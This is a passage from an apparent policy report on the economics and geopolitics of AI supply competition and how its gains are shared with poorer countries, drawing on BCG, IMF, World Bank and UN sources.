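| One | 60 | 40 | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Two | 47 | 53 | 1,420 | 710 | 1,420 |
| Three | 40 | 60 | 1,800 | 400 | 1,200 |
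| Enough to push the price down to cost | 20 | 80 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 |

The second supplier adds about 620 to users' gains and the third adds 380. Total profit falls by a quarter between one supplier and three, to 1,200, all of which goes to the suppliers' owners. A country without a supplier benefits only from the lower price.

The cheapest of these markets still excludes many poor users. Someone who would pay at most 30 for a unit buys nothing whether the market has one, two or three suppliers. The price would fall below 30 only with at least eight.

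The example also leaves out the cost of developing a model. If each supplier has to spend 500 on development, two suppliers still make a profit, but a third would lose 100. A government that wanted a third supplier would have to cover the loss, while users everywhere would gain from the lower price. A national programme can therefore benefit foreigners at its own taxpayers' expense, even unintentionally.

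Actual prices differ much more than in the example. In May 2026, according to the consulting firm BCG, China's top model, Kimi K2.6, cost $1.71 per million tokens (the pieces of words that models process), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $11.25. Buyers presumably get something for paying more than six times as much, so the two models are not close substitutes for every task. But many users who couldn't afford the American model can afford the Chinese one.

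### Exclusive blocs would bring back the monopoly price

These gains disappear if users can't switch. Suppose two suppliers divide the world into equal blocs, and each bloc may buy only from its own supplier. Each supplier then charges 60, as a monopolist would, and users gain 400 in each bloc, or 800 in total. The concentration index falls from 10,000 to 5,000, but users are no better off than under a monopoly. If half the users in each bloc could switch and the suppliers charged those users a separate price, users would gain about 1,110 in total.

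BCG argues that the United States and China are building increasingly incompatible sets of chips, cloud services and models. Most software written for Nvidia's chips would need rewriting to run on Huawei's. Apple has to work with Alibaba on AI features in China and with OpenAI elsewhere. In 2024 BCG thought other countries could still mix American and Chinese products, but it now expects both governments to press those countries to choose a side.

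This is a prediction, supported mostly by examples. BCG scores countries on 19 indicators of their ability to supply AI, such as capital, talent and energy, but none measures how hard it is for a customer to switch. BCG also says that open-weight models may still work on either side's hardware.

Countries may follow a powerful partner's lead even without an explicit threat. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) compares AI with genetically modified crops. Countries with closer ties to the European Union were more likely to ratify a treaty on the safety of such organisms early, while those closer to the United States ratified later or not at all. The World Bank advises developing countries to buy AI from several countries and make sure they can replace each product without rebuilding everything else. India's UPI and Brazil's Pix payment networks work like this, because many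 banks and apps connect to one shared system. The World Bank concedes that products from different countries may not work well together and may come with conflicting legal requirements.

### Free AI still misses many of the poorest people

ChatGPT has had a free version since its launch in 2022, so its adoption shows how far a low price can spread the use of AI. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted it, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. The gap between whole populations is wider, because a smaller share of people in poor countries are online. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) puts the number of people offline at 2.2 billion.

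In sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools lack regular electricity and 68% lack consistent internet access. Another frontier programme wouldn't solve either problem. Imported systems can also give bad advice. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests.

Cheap systems built for local conditions have done better. Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana that works by text message, gave pupils nearly a year of learning for as little as $5 each. Rival programmes help projects like this when they release open-weight models that local developers can adapt. Someone still has to pay those developers and collect data in local languages.

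### Estimates of inequality between countries

Most economic estimates suggest that poorer countries will gain from AI but fall further behind richer ones. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Better access and preparation would reduce the difference but probably not remove it. The IMF also estimates that, under the right conditions, AI could make sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4% bigger over a decade, or roughly 0.4% a year, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dunya News.

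The benefits may also reach only a few people within each country. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, value the time AI currently saves at $2.7 trillion a year. Their index of how unevenly this value is spread across occupations is close to 1 when a small group gets nearly all of it. Developing economies score near 1, and high-income countries average between 0.4 and 0.5. The data cover only Anthropic's models, so they miss people who use cheaper Chinese ones. Valuing time by its labour cost also makes an hour saved by a nurse in Malawi look almost worthless, even if it greatly benefits her patients.

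In another IMF paper, *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) warn that AI could widen gaps within countries between skilled and unskilled workers, and between older people who own assets and younger people who live on wages.

The World Bank is more optimistic. Its press release *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) says generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and make workers meaningfully more productive in 16.2%. In high-income countries, the figures are 14.2% and 18.7%. This doesn't contradict the IMF's estimates, because a country can gain more than it loses and still fall behind a country that gains more. The percentages also count all jobs equally, regardless of how much each one pays.

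By far the largest estimate comes from *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. It assumes that machines take over all economic tasks in the leading economies within 15 years and that growth there reaches about 18% a year. Poorer countries automate in the same way ten years later. After 25 years, average income in low- and middle-income countries outside China is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay.

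A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer, since an economy that grows 18% a year becomes 5.2 times as big in ten years. If growth were only 5%, a ten-year delay would leave incomes at about 61% of what they would have been without the delay. The result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate, which is far above most economists' forecasts. Even in the central case, people in poorer countries end up much richer than they are today.

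The ten-year delay is partly a matter of wages. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. In the model:

delay = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If costs halve every three years, a country whose ratio of machine costs to wages is ten times less favourable faces a delay of about ten years, because a tenfold fall in costs takes about 3.3 halvings.

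A second supplier that lowered prices equally everywhere wouldn't shorten this delay. A price fall from 60 to 47, as in the Cournot example, would bring automation forward by about 13 months in both Seattle and Lilongwe, but Lilongwe would still be ten years behind. Halving machine costs only in poorer countries would cut the delay by three years. Coefficient Giving values each year of faster adoption at about $42.6 trillion in present-value income. Even a hundredth of that figure would justify a very large subsidy.

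### Whether most countries face a permanent periphery

Countries without frontier AI may lose income, and Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, that they could also lose the ability to influence the countries that have it. Americans who lose their jobs to AI can vote for a government that taxes AI companies and shares out the money, but workers in other countries can't vote in American elections and have no claim on the tax.

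Leicht also argues that American companies and officials might put foreign customers last because they fear that rivals will copy the models, because the models could be misused, and because computing capacity is short. A country that responded by favouring weaker domestic AI would make its other industries less competitive and then have to protect those too. It would keep getting richer, but it would have less and less to offer the leaders. Leicht thinks middle powers are more likely to make this mistake than poor countries, which have fewer valuable assets to use badly.

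The argument assumes that AI keeps improving quickly, that American developers earn most of the gains, and that the best models give a decisive advantage. A large and growing American share of world output would make the argument more plausible. Gaps between countries have sometimes lasted. In 1800 Britain's output per person was about five times Mali's, and today it is about 25 times. But South Korea was also poor in 1960 and is now rich, so "permanent" is too strong a word for most countries.

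The usual reply is that AI companies will still need other countries' factories, workers, data and materials, though these give a country bargaining power only if they are hard to replace.

Workers keep the most power if robots remain bad at physical work. The many young people in poorer countries could then specialise in making goods for export, which Coefficient Giving accepts would change its conclusions a lot. If robots become cheap and capable, low wages will no longer attract factories. Existing factories are harder to replace quickly, but few low-income countries have drug production comparable to what Leicht points to in India.

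Data gives many developing countries less bargaining power than its volume suggests, because each holder has too little of it to demand much in return. The World Bank finds that data in these countries is scattered across government agencies and informal systems, and divided among dozens or hundreds of languages.

Minerals can bring in money. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about 70% of the world's cobalt, and the price more than doubled in 2025 after the government suspended exports and then imposed quotas. But the World Bank notes that mining rarely gives a country bargaining power over AI unless it can also process what it mines. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* reports that Washington has also signed more than 28 agreements on critical minerals. These agreements give it alternatives to many individual sellers.

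Countries that want to host data centres compete with each other too. India has offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047, and Uzbekistan offers tax exemptions and cheap electricity. Users benefit when AI suppliers compete, but these offers benefit the suppliers. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* warns that middle-income countries could end up hosting data centres and labelling data for low pay without gaining any control over the technology.

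### What the United States and China have delivered

The American and Chinese governments have both promised to share AI with poorer countries, but there is much more evidence of announcements than of deliveries. The 33 groups of companies in the American export programme have 19 lead companies between them. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) explains that selection brings government support but not a contract. In July, officials warned that the Commerce and State departments didn't have enough staff for the work.

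American partnerships have also gone mainly to rich countries. The World Bank lists 14 countries that have signed the Pax Silica declaration on supply chains, and only India and the Philippines are developing countries. Large American-backed computing projects are going to rich Gulf states, most notably a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to BCG.

China has more experience of building infrastructure in poor countries. Its Digital Silk Road, which began in 2015, covers undersea cables, 5G networks and data centres, and Chinese companies have built, financed or operated over a third of Africa's commercial ports. These ports aren't evidence that African countries will get good AI, though. China's most specific promise on AI is a thousand training places a year, or one for every 5.4 million people in low- and middle-income countries outside China.

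Companies have given people far more access to AI than either government's programme has. India has more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, and Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in total downloads in late 2025. According to the World Bank, most people who used four leading chatbots (three American and one Chinese) in 2025 lived in developing countries, although much of this use is still shallow. This is good evidence that competition spreads access, but no evidence that it spreads ownership.

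### Ways to share the gains

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Claire Dennis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing resources such as compute, widening access to AI systems, and passing on some of the money made from AI. Each can help people who don't benefit from competition between programmes, but each depends on someone continuing to provide it.

**Shared compute** lets researchers and companies train or adapt models on machines they couldn't afford. India's government rents chips to Indian developers for less than a dollar an hour. An international version would be harder to run, because the country supplying the chips could restrict who used them, and would have some reason to, since a user could train a dangerous model as well as a medical one. Recipients also need engineers, because free computing time is of little use to a ministry with nobody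 who can adapt a model.

**Subsidised access** is sometimes in the supplier's interest. In the Cournot example, both sides would gain if a supplier charged a poor user 25 for something that costs 20 to supply and is worth 30 to the user. The supplier would only have to stop richer customers from buying at the same price. In November 2025 OpenAI began giving new Indian subscribers a free year of one of its paid plans. But a company can end a discount once customers depend on it, and a government that pays for one can ask for political support in return. A rival supplier limits what either can demand if the recipient can still switch.

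**Open-weight release** protects users best against such demands, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. It also pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. In the example, that would raise users' gain to 3,200 but leave no profit to pay for development. Open release therefore depends on companies that earn money elsewhere or governments willing to pay. It also creates a security risk, since a developer can't recall a model after finding that it helps people make weapons. Leicht thinks Chinese companies are already moving away from open release.

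**Profit-sharing** would spread income directly. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, for example 1% of world output. That is about $1.1 trillion a year today, far more than any company earns, so the promise costs little to make. It would be hard to enforce once profits were that large, because the company might be more powerful than most of the countries expecting payment. Its home government might also want to tax the money first.

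Users as a whole would gain less from a modest share of profits than from competition. In the example with three suppliers, a tenth of the profits is 120, while adding the second supplier alone raised users' gains by 620. But a profit-sharing scheme could give all 120 to people too poor to buy anything.

The law of the sea already contains a similar promise. Under the 1982 UN convention, most states that extract oil or minerals from their continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore must eventually pay up to 7% of the value for other countries to share. By 2025 nobody had paid anything, mainly because hardly anyone had produced oil that far out, so the promise had gone untested for decades.

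**International funds** could pay for electricity, training and local data, which matter more in the poorest countries than cheaper models do. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund (UN News, 2026) to support skills, data and affordable computing power (South Asian Herald). That is about 56 cents for each person in low- and middle-income countries outside China. BCG expects the biggest American technology companies to invest more than $800 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would spend $3 billion in less than a day and a half.

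Governments at the summit endorsed a voluntary declaration that guaranteed no country any particular amount of money or compute. UN members have also agreed to form a network to exchange advice on building AI capacity. But a capacity-building fund was still a proposal when the Congolese prime minister backed it at the United Nations in September (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*).

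The proposals for raising the money are also voluntary. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists bonds backed by donors' pledges, debt forgiveness for countries that invest in AI skills, and grants that depend on results. Paying for results discourages waste, but it favours countries whose administrations already work well. Indonesian officials took kickbacks to rig the tender for a temporary national data centre, costing the state about 140.8 billion rupiah. Investigators caught them, but a country with weaker courts might never have discovered the fraud.

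Regional programmes may start sooner. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are implementing their AI 10 Billion initiative in five countries, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026).

COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion. Vaccines were scarce, rich governments had signed their own contracts with manufacturers, and India, the scheme's main source, suspended large exports when its own cases rose. A fund that had to buy scarce chips or computing time would face the same problem unless it secured its supply early.

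### A say in how AI develops

These schemes don't necessarily give recipients any influence over future models. An open-weight model lets a country change its own copy, but the developer still decides what to build next. Competition gives countries with large markets some influence, since no AI company wants to lose the Indian market. It gives much less to Barbados, whose prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the UN that every state should have the opportunity to shape the rules.

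Many governments now want this. The chair of a UN Security Council debate in September said that 128 delegations had raised AI that year, up from five delegations four years earlier. These governments don't all want the same rules. Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria objected to treating AI mainly as a danger, and Argentina opposed regulating it in advance.

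Rival powers can use these disagreements to win supporters for their own rules. China's new organisation gives its members a seat, but Beijing proposed the body and hosts it. The UN is less dependent on either power. Its scientific panel on AI has 40 experts, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). But the panel can only advise, and no UN body can make an American or Chinese company change a model. Many poor countries would also struggle to prepare for negotiations over rules that could force such changes. By mid-2026, Rwanda was the only one of the world's 25 low-income countries to have published a national AI strategy.
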